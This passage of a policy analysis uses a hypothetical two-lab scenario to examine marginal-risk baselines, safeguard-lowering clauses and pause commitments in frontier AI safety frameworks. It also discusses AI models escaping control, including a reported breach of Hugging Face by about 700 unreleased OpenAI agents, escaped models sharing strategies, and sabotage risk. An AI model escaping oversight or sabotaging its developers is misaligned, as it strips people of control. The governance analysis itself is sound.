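A planned release by Lab A would matter more, because it would put the model within attackers' reach. Lab B should then compare its own model with what attackers could do using Lab A's released model with its safeguards working. If those safeguards held attackers to 7%, Lab B's unguarded release would still add 9 points. Until Lab A actually released its model, Lab B's release would add the full 10 points.

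### What developers' frameworks compare with

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two approaches. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under static historical standards, a developer sets its threshold relative to a fixed point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it. Under marginal risk assessment, the developer considers what its model adds to whatever is already possible. The Forum uses "marginal risk" only for comparisons with a moving baseline, whereas Chen and Alaga use it for comparisons with any baseline, including a fixed one such as 2023. Readers who see the term in a safety framework therefore need to check which meaning is intended.

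The Forum also separates the decision about whether a model has a dangerous ability from the later decision about whether it is safe enough to release once safeguards are in place. A developer can use a different baseline for each.

Google's wording dates from 17 April 2026, and the wording in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 7 April 2026. Williams and colleagues quote the versions that Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025. The Forum describes Anthropic's policy as of mid-2025. Anthropic replaced that policy with a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, so the Anthropic entry below is out of date unless the rewrite kept the same baseline.

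| Framework and purpose | What the developer compares the model with | Would Lab A's secret model count? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026: deciding whether a model has reached a misuse level | "a baseline without generative AI" | No |
| Google, 2026: judging the risk left after safeguards on use | "other publicly available models", as one factor among several | No |
| Google, 2026: judging whether security for the weights is adequate | "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles" | Possibly |
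| Meta, 2026: choosing which catastrophic outcomes to cover | Existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI" | No |
| Meta, 2026: measuring how much a model helps people | Existing resources, including "existing AI models" | Not in practice |
| Microsoft, 2025 | "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models | No |
| Amazon, 2025 | "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Probably not |
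| Anthropic, mid-2025: first assessment, before safeguards | The situation in 2023 | No |

If Lab B followed Google's framework, it would use two baselines. To decide whether its model had reached the cyber level, it would compare the model with a world without generative AI and find a rise of slightly more than 14 points. When it later judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable, it could take into account any other public models that were at the same level and had weaker protections. In the example no such model is on the market, and Lab A's model would not count because Google's text refers specifically to models that are "publicly available" or "publicly deployed".

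The clause on security is looser. One way Google may find its security adequate is by matching what others apply to comparable models, but the clause omits the word "public". Read literally, it would let a developer in Lab B's position learn in confidence that Lab A guarded its weights badly and then protect its own no better, which would give thieves a second easy target. The drafters probably did not intend this. Elsewhere, Google says it may adjust its recommended security where a model is no more capable than "publicly available models that have weaker security". Adding "publicly available" to the security clause would remove the doubt.

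Google has also changed what it requires of the models used for comparison. According to the Forum, Google's February 2025 version allowed an adjustment if a model resembled widely available ones that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Since September 2025, the test has been whether the other models have weaker security, so another company's poor security can satisfy it without any evidence about harm.

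Some of Google's thresholds need no comparison with other tools. For example, Google tracks whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Whether Lab B's model met that description would not depend on what Lab A had built.

Meta's framework uses two baselines that are hard to reconcile. The first is a world without AI. An outcome falls within the framework only if attackers cannot currently cause it using existing tools without general-purpose AI, and Meta describes its main cyberattack scenarios in terms of savings in cost or time over what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The second baseline includes AI. Meta defines an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task, as a comparison with a control group that may use existing AI models.

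Lab B would measure a 10-point rise if it gave its control group the best public model, but about 14 points if it gave the group only search engines and textbooks. A company that used the smaller figure for a threshold written about a world without AI would understate its model's effect. Lab A's model would affect neither study, since Lab B cannot give it to volunteers. Lab B's own unreleased models are a bigger worry because Lab B can supply them. A control group with access to one might do almost as well as the group testing the new model, even though no outside attacker could use either model.

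Meta's superseded 2025 wording gave rival models more influence. Williams and colleagues quote a rule that a model reached the critical level only if an attack scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so Meta's model could stay below that level if attackers had an equally capable rival model. In 2026 Meta made "substantially contribute to" its main standard, defining it as being a material factor in the outcome. Two models can both meet that standard. The older phrase, "uniquely enable", remains in one of the two routes to the critical level.

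Meta also widened its definition of the models the framework covers. The 2025 version applied to models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this meant that a stronger secret model at Lab A could have put a competitor's model out of scope. Under the 2026 version, a model can qualify by meeting any of three criteria, none of which depends on rivals' undisclosed models. It qualifies if it is more capable than Meta's own existing models in a dangerous area, if it is at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, or if its training passes a set amount of computing power.

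Another possible difference is whether other frontier models count among the tools that already exist. In 2025 the Forum described Meta as counting them, but the 2026 text excludes them. Meta does not mention this reversal in its list of changes, so the Forum may have read the earlier version differently.

Microsoft's 2025 wording is the clearest about rivals. Microsoft considers what a model adds to tools and information that are "currently available", which excludes anything another company keeps internal. Amazon's wording is ambiguous because "publicly available" might describe only "research", in which case "existing tools" could include secret ones. Amazon's example, internet search, suggests that it meant tools the public can use. Williams and colleagues think the phrase might include other companies' models, but they aren't certain.

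Under the fixed 2023 baseline that the Forum attributes to Anthropic, Lab B's release would add 14 points regardless of what Lab A had built or what else was on the market. That baseline applied only to the assessment before safeguards. A separate clause allowed Anthropic to reconsider its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer follows the rule that a release may add no more than one percentage point to the risk from the best model on the market. An attacker using the best model starts with a 6% chance of success. If each release adds the full point, the tenth raises that chance to 16%, the same level Lab B's unguarded release would have reached. Attackers making 100 attempts a year would then succeed 16 times on average instead of 6, even though every developer kept to the rule. Five developers each releasing two models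 a year would make those ten releases in one year.

The Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Chen and Alaga make the same criticism of post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe while the combined danger becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline would make the gradual increase visible. If the limit were 8 percentage points above the 2023 level of 2%, the first four releases would pass and the fifth, at 11%, would not.

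Counting secret models in the baseline would hide the gradual drift in risk. Lab A could train, but not release, nine models that would raise an attacker's chance of success from 6% to 15% in one-point steps. Lab B could then release a model at 16% and claim that it had added only one point. Attackers' actual chance would jump from 6% to 16%, and nobody outside the two companies would have seen the intermediate steps.

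Safety rules in other industries also compare new systems with old ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Safety therefore stays level or improves with each new system. A rule that allows each AI model to be slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous one on sale instead lets safety decline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

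The comparison also fails when models cause harm without an attacker. An attacker targeting a power grid will generally pick the most useful model, so a second model of equal strength may add little risk. With accidents, each model can add its own risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, where a second such model could double the danger. If ten companies each release such a model, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one escape is about 9.6%. Yet a company that compared its model only with the most dangerous existing one would report no increase in risk.

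Critics also object that marginal figures can leave most of a risk unassigned. In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one reader imagined three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The outcome depends on whichever developer gets there first. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so each can truthfully say that its own participation adds 2.88 points. Together the three contributions total less than 9 points, leaving about 80 points that no developer counts as its own.

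The reader invented those inputs, so they are not evidence of how large the real risk is. The calculation also assumes that developers do not affect one another. In the comment on *marginal risk is bs*, the reader acknowledges that the calculation ignores both the possibility of coordination and the greater likelihood that somebody will defect when more parties are involved. A company that stays out of a race may make it easier for the others to slow down, and subtracting one risk figure from another would not show this.

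### The case against a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline can require safeguards that no longer protect anyone. Suppose another company permanently releases the weights of a model that gives attackers a 16% chance of success, and Lab B then finishes an equally capable model. Lab B's model adds 14 percentage points over the tools of 2023, so Lab B has to install strict filters, which will also refuse some legitimate requests from security engineers. An attacker who is refused can download the other model and still succeed 16% of the time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same argument for models with downloadable weights, saying that the added risk is minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It acknowledges, however, that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with these alternatives.

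The safeguards may still prevent more risk than this suggests. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model is most useful to them, or may find it hard to switch, particularly from a chatbot on a website to a model they have to run themselves. Suppose a fifth of attackers would fail to find or use the downloadable model and would fall back on tools that give them a 6% chance. The average chance across all attackers would then be 14% with Lab B's filters and 16% without them, so the filters would prevent 2 percentage points of risk. The best public model is therefore a fair baseline only to the extent that attackers can and do use it. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths and achieve more than they could with either alone.

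The Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals began selling an ordinary hacking kit that raised the attacker's chance to 5%, comparing with 2023 would mean wrongly attributing the kit's 3 points to AI. Defences change too. If grid operators have repaired the weaknesses that 2023 tools exploited, testers have to decide whether to run those tools against the old defences or the new ones. Testers may also struggle to recruit a control group that works as people did in 2023, because ordinary search engines now return answers written by AI.

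The Forum also gives a commercial reason for a moving baseline. A static one could hold back a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and might be impossible to sustain without industry-wide standards. This argument is weaker than the one about useless safeguards, because an expensive safeguard can still prevent harm. The Forum's members would also have to pay for the safeguards. The Forum acknowledges that an irresponsible developer could shift a moving baseline for everyone, and it describes the choice between the two baselines as unresolved.

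As one approach, it suggests that developers match the current industry standard for safety and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check them. This would stop a company from falling below its rivals, but would not help if standards were already low across the industry.

Lab B can report different figures for different purposes. It can say that its release would raise attackers' chance of success to 16%, which is 10 points above their chance today and 14 points above their chance in 2023. The 10-point figure shows how much this release would change, and the total is needed to decide whether the result is tolerable. Publishing both comparisons would take little extra work and would follow Chen and Alaga's first recommendation, that developers make clear which type of baseline they use.

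They also recommend that developers be more open about risk factors and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. It is harder for one company to act on the combined risk. Suppose the developers in the ten-release example agreed that the attacker's chance should never exceed 12%. The sixth release would reach that limit, and the seventh developer would have to add stronger safeguards or wait, even though its model added no more risk than each of the others. Every company would then have a reason to release early, unless the agreement also required the first six to tighten their safeguards as the total rose.

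## Deciding whether a rival's hidden capability should change safeguards or a pause

Lab B now knows that its own model can attack a power grid, and that releasing it without safeguards would raise an attacker's chance of success from 6% to 16%. Suppose strict usage filters would limit that chance to 7%, but are expensive and turn away some legitimate customers. After hearing about Lab A's secret model, one manager wants to loosen the filters because Lab A built such a model first, while another wants to delay the release for six months. Developers' policies treat lowering safeguards and delaying a model as separate decisions, and a hidden rival model affects them differently.

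### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated 15 April 2025) includes a clause, reproduced by Williams and colleagues, that applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk. Because the clause covers models that a rival has developed but not released, a model like Lab A's could in principle trigger it.

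OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the situation before it changes anything, which means confirming both what the rival model can do and that its safeguards are weak. Lab B's confidential account of a test at Lab A would probably not be enough, since Lab B cannot repeat the test or see how Lab A protects its weights. Published independent tests might be enough, but then the capability would no longer be secret.

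The change must also not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". While Lab A's model stays on Lab A's computers, removing Lab B's filters would raise an attacker's chance of success from 7% to 16%. If anyone could download Lab A's model and have a 15% chance of success with it, removing the filters would add only 1 percentage point. The clause gives no figure for a meaningful rise, so developers could disagree about whether 1 point is negligible or unacceptable.

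OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change. If Lab B explained its decision honestly, it would reveal Lab A's secret and might break the promise it made when it heard that secret. Without an explanation, outsiders could not judge the decision, and attackers would still learn that Lab B's filters were weaker.

OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. This is almost impossible when the rival, like Lab A, lets no outsider use its model, because that protects more than any filter on a product for sale. Lab B could meet the condition only if Lab A's protection had failed, for example because a thief had posted the weights online.

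When the rival's model is sold openly, however, the condition sets a very low minimum. Suppose Lab B's filters stop 95% of attempted grid attacks and a careless competitor's stop 20%. Lab B could let its own figure fall to 25% and still be more protective than the competitor. Every other developer could do the same, and the least careful company would then set the standard for the industry. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but the company that assesses that risk would also save money by loosening its safeguards. The savings can be large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

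Clauses like this became easier to invoke over time. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures and posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause.

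OpenAI's clause may not last either. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, explaining that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by late November. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to place Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes protections from research to release. Anyone relying on the 2025 clause should check whether OpenAI has changed it.

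### Whether the rival model makes the safeguard pointless

The usual defence of such a clause is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues break this claim into three steps that the developer has to establish: the other model has crossed a capability threshold, it lacks equivalent safeguards, and lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

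Developers struggle with the capability step even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Lab B would have to make the same judgement about a model it has never used.

Safeguards are just as hard to compare. A company may keep some of its measures secret, and others leave no trace in the model's answers. Two companies may also get equally good protection from quite different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. If Lab B overestimates Lab A's capability or underestimates Lab A's safeguards, loosening Lab B's own safeguards will look safer than it is. Even if Lab B were 90% sure of each of the three steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, it would be only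 73% sure of the conclusion.

For misuse, the last step requires that attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

A secret model meets neither the awareness condition nor the switching condition. Attackers who have never heard of Lab A's model cannot choose it over Lab B's, and those who have heard rumours cannot buy access.

The condition about combining models holds while Lab A's model is secret, but only because attackers do not have it, and it could fail as soon as they do. Suppose a grid attack has two stages, breaking in and then taking control. One model succeeds at the first stage 80% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. Either model alone succeeds at the whole attack 16% of the time. An attacker who used each model for its better stage would succeed 64% of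 the time, assuming that the stages are independent and the attacker can pass the work from one model to the other. A developer that weakened its filters because a rival's model was just as good could thus quadruple an attacker's chance of success.

According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company consider others' open models when deciding how well to guard its own model against theft. They found it less clear whether a company may do the same for safeguards on use and behaviour. Lab A's model is not open, so it would not count in either case.

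Lowering a safeguard may also weaken a company's legal position. If Lab B installs filters against grid attacks and later weakens them, it will struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. Showing that the attacker could have used another model might not help either. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

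### Why loss of control is different

Keeping a model secret protects against misuse by outsiders much better than it protects against the model itself, because a model that escapes its developer's control can do damage even if it has no outside customers. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to the METR investigation cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

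Risks of this kind also add up across companies, as in the earlier example of ten models. If Lab A's model and Lab B's each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control this year, the probability that at least one escapes is 1.99%. If Lab B then relaxed its monitoring and doubled its own model's risk to 2%, the combined risk would rise by 0.99 percentage points to 2.98%. Without Lab A's model, the same decision would add 1 point, so the presence of Lab A's model reduces the risk added by Lab B's decision by only 0.01 points.

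The two models' 1% chances of escaping are probably not independent, because developers use similar training and monitoring methods. Suppose that if one model escaped, the other would have a 50% chance of escaping too. The probability of at least one escape would then be 1.5%, compared with 1.99% if the chances were independent, but the probability of both escaping would be 0.5% instead of 0.01%. Two escapes could be much worse than one. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control.

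Like the grid finding, news of such a failure at Lab A should make Lab B raise its own 1% estimate and strengthen its monitoring, especially if the two labs use similar monitoring systems.

### When Anthropic would delay a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic commits to | Effect of a hidden rival model |
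|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | One such model means Anthropic is not in this situation |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does | One poorly protected model means Anthropic is not in this situation |
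| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | None, unless the safeguard itself is secret |

The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. An ability to attack power grids would not count, so if Lab B had copied Anthropic's policy, it would not have to delay anything because of its grid test, whatever Lab A had found.

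These commitments also don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak protections. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the table leaves out, but admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic must meet extra reporting requirements when it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. Its risk report must then cover what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how comparing itself with them affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy,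 the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board.

This procedure makes it harder for a few executives to use a rumour about a rival as an excuse. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, and Anthropic may redact sensitive details from the public version of the report. The board might therefore read about a secret rival model that outsiders never hear of. A sceptical board member could cite Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis, which refers to risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. A model that its owner can still restrict access to or switch off does not obviously fit that description.

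### How secrecy affects "clear evidence"

To show that it is in the lead, Anthropic has to rule out a highly capable model at every competitor. Suppose it has five serious competitors and thinks each has a 10% chance of hiding such a model. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of them is hiding one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 95% sure, Anthropic would have to put each competitor's chance at about 1%. The policy does not set a percentage for "clear evidence", but few people would describe a 59% probability that way.

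Independence is a strong assumption, because competitors hire one another's staff and read the same research, so a breakthrough at one makes a breakthrough at another more likely. But even if all five always succeeded or failed together, the probability that none had a hidden model would be 90%, still short of 95%. Anthropic would also need to be confident that no competitor was about to develop such a model, which is harder to establish than whether one already has.

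Denials would help a little. Suppose a competitor would deny having such a model 95% of the time if it had none, and 30% of the time if it were hiding one. A denial would then lower the estimated chance that it was hiding one from 10% to about 3%, and denials from five competitors would make Anthropic 84% sure that none of them had such a model. Inspections would help much more. If an inspector would find 95% of hidden models and never raised a false alarm, a clean inspection would lower the estimate from 10% to about 0.6%, and clean inspections of all five would make Anthropic 97% sure. This is a strong reason to want outside verification, but no developer can arrange it for its competitors.

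Clear evidence is rare, so what a policy requires without it matters a great deal. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic reversed its starting point in February 2026. Previously, it began with strong protections for future models and would weaken them only if competitors had not adopted similar ones. It now begins with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. But if it cannot tell what its competitors have, the new policy does not require the stronger protections that the old one would have kept.

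### The argument that pausing alone backfires

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that developers face a collective-action problem, in which each would be worse off acting cautiously alone even if all would be better off acting cautiously together. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

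Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the new policy. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies were finished. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve some future protections alone, and cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

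Whether a pause increases risk depends on how much it raises a competitor's chance of leading. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if Lab B leads and 5% if a careless competitor leads, and the competitor has a 30% chance of leading. The overall risk is 2.9%. A six-month pause for safety work would cut the risk if Lab B leads to 1%. If the pause also raised the competitor's chance of leading to 60%, the overall risk would rise to 3.4%. If it raised that chance only to 40%, the overall risk would fall to 2.6%. In this example, Lab B should pause as long as the competitor's chance of leading would stay below 47.5%.

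A hidden rival can weaken the case against pausing. If the careless competitor is already far ahead in secret, Lab B has no lead to lose by pausing. If there is a 90% chance that the competitor leads whatever Lab B does, a pause slightly reduces the overall risk, from 4.7% to 4.6%. Anyone who argues that Lab B must hurry because a rival may secretly be ahead needs to show that hurrying could still change the outcome.

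Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but they criticise Anthropic's response. They think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and a report in which it admitted high risk but defended a release would not have the same effect. They worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adding the reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange. They argue that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has, and that it could have made more commitments that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

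Even so, Williams and Freund conclude that admitting to constraints is better than leaving in place a promise that the company would not honour. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy had an escape clause, and it also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have forced it to stop work.

Developers have paused training briefly on their own. The Free Press Journal reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned frontier training run on hold, because of concerns about its own models. A two-week pause is a weak test of the collective-action argument, which is mainly about delays long enough for a competitor to take the lead, but it suggests that a developer can stop to install better monitoring without waiting for proof that its rivals will stop too.

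### Allowing more caution but never less

A simple rule would settle many of these cases: an unverified report about a rival's hidden capability may justify more precautions, but never fewer. Lab B could respond to a rumour by bringing forward its grid test, limiting access to its model or delaying a release, but not by loosening a filter.

The rule works well for safeguards because, as the earlier comparison showed, an unnecessary test does far less harm than a wrongly loosened protection. Its main weakness is that a rival could spread false alarms to slow Lab B down. Lab B can limit the damage by setting an end date for any new restriction in advance. For example, it could restrict access for six weeks while it runs the test, then lift the restriction if the result is clean and nothing else has come to light. The rule allows Lab B to return to the precautions it had before the rumour.

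The decision is harder when a model has defensive uses. Suppose Lab B hears that thieves may have stolen Lab A's model, and Lab B's own model could help grid operators find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Delay would leave the operators exposed. Lab B could give vetted operators early access and keep the filters for everyone else, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos to selected organisations. But if proper vetting takes two months, the rule would forbid Lab B to use an unconfirmed theft as a reason to shorten it. If the theft were real, keeping to the full two months could be the wrong decision. Lab B should try to confirm the theft with Lab A or the authorities before it considers an exception.

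It is not always clear whether pausing is the more cautious choice. In the earlier calculation, a pause increased the overall risk when it raised the careless competitor's chance of taking the lead to 60%. A strict version of the rule would still forbid Lab B from cancelling a planned pause in response to a rumoured competitor. That is probably the right default, because a lab can always use the excuse that someone else may be ahead, and this is nearly impossible to disprove. But the board should be able to override the default if it has verified evidence and explains its decision in writing.

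Anthropic's policy requires clear evidence of a lead to trigger its commitment to delay, but the commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rumour about a rival's hidden model could therefore end a delay that only clear evidence could have started. Anthropic could fix this by requiring the same standard of evidence to end a delay as to begin one.

### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes racing safer

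Secrecy makes a delay hard to justify, but knowing how far rivals have got could make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses game theory to study companies competing to build a very powerful AI. In its model, more information about capabilities tends to increase the danger.

A version with two companies shows why. Each company has a skill level, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a company down, so the company with the higher skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each company cares only about finishing first with a safe AI.

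If neither company knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose full safety, because cutting corners would improve a company's chance of winning too little to justify the danger. The chance of disaster is then zero. If each company knows only its own skill, it does best to set its safety level at half its skill. The winner's skill averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33%.

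If both skill levels are public, the highest safety level at which the more skilled company is sure to win equals its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3, because the other company could not overtake it even by abandoning safety. If it chose a higher level, the other company could choose less safety and finish first. A lead of 1 or more allows full safety. Close races are common, however, and the average chance of disaster is 42%.

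The model leaves out inspections, agreements and second chances. It also assumes that companies calculate correctly from the same starting beliefs. A real company may be far ahead without realising it and rush for no reason. Suppose Lab A would finish all its safety work if it knew nobody was close, leaving a 1% chance of catastrophe. If it is uncertain about its rivals, it rushes and the chance is 5%. If it knew a rival was level, it would rush even more and the chance would be 8%. With a 30% chance that a rival is level, sharing everyone's progress would lower the expected risk from 5% to 3.1%. With a 70% chance, sharing would raise it to 5.9%. Sharing lowers the expected risk only when the chance that a rival is level is below about 57%.

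News of a rival's progress is most dangerous when the race is close and the companies have no agreement to slow down. News about a danger has a different effect, because Lab B can learn that models at its level may be able to attack a power grid, and test for that ability, without learning how far ahead Lab A is.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported figures that developers usually keep from their rivals. The figures showed how OpenAI's models had improved at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of data. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

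His measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that the developers kept out of its training data. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which testers calculate by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. Lower figures are better, and OpenAI's fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then to about 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then to 47%.

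Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, although he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Exame notes that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is a forecast rather than the proposed limit, and that the essay announces no agreement between companies.

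Under a common limit, Lab A and Lab B would both promise to stop at the same point, so Lab B would not have to guess whether Lab A had a secret model before deciding to stop. It would still need some way to check that Lab A had kept its promise. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, no figures comparable to OpenAI's are available from other developers.

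Comparing the figures would be difficult even if every company published them. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which other developers do not have, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their reported average losses per token will be 0.80 and 1.00. Developers could avoid this distortion by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

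A limit on pretraining would also miss abilities that models gain later. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's figures despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. If Lab A's model had learned to attack power grids through later training and reasoning, Lab B could not have detected this from the model's perplexity.

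## Applying thresholds to one's own unreleased model

Lab A has its own thresholds, and only Lab A can apply them to the grid finding, because nobody else knows about it. The lab has to decide when its thresholds take effect, which protections its staff must work under, and when to tell anyone else.

### When a threshold takes effect

A threshold that applies only at release does not cover anything that happens earlier, or any model the company never releases. Lab A could run its model on its own computers for years without the threshold applying. Google comes closest to this approach. It commits to a full assessment of dangerous abilities before a model's first external deployment, but promises earlier checks only "as appropriate". It may also skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the risk.

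A threshold that applies only once a model is in wide internal use covers its use by hundreds of employees, but not by the pilot group before them. That gap is serious if the danger is that the model escapes, since one careless user may be enough to let it out. The company also has to define "wide", and a fixed limit, such as 100 users, would encourage managers to stay just below it.

Applying thresholds from a model's first internal use would cover the pilot group. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos when it spent 24 hours checking an early version before staff used it widely. But training and testing happen before internal use, and a model may already have access to software tools during those stages.

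A threshold that applies during training leaves the fewest gaps but is the hardest to apply, because the model keeps changing. If Lab A ran its grid test every two weeks, the model could have the ability for almost two weeks before the next test. OpenAI tests a version partway through training if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, so the protection depends on the forecasts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser, stating only that risk assessment "may take place" during development.

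### Anthropic's rules for internal models

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and what it does to limit them. Each report describes the position on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly released model. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has concluded that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated AI research than models in an earlier report. An internal model automatically meets this condition if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Misalignment risk here means, roughly, the risk that an AI system with wide access could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

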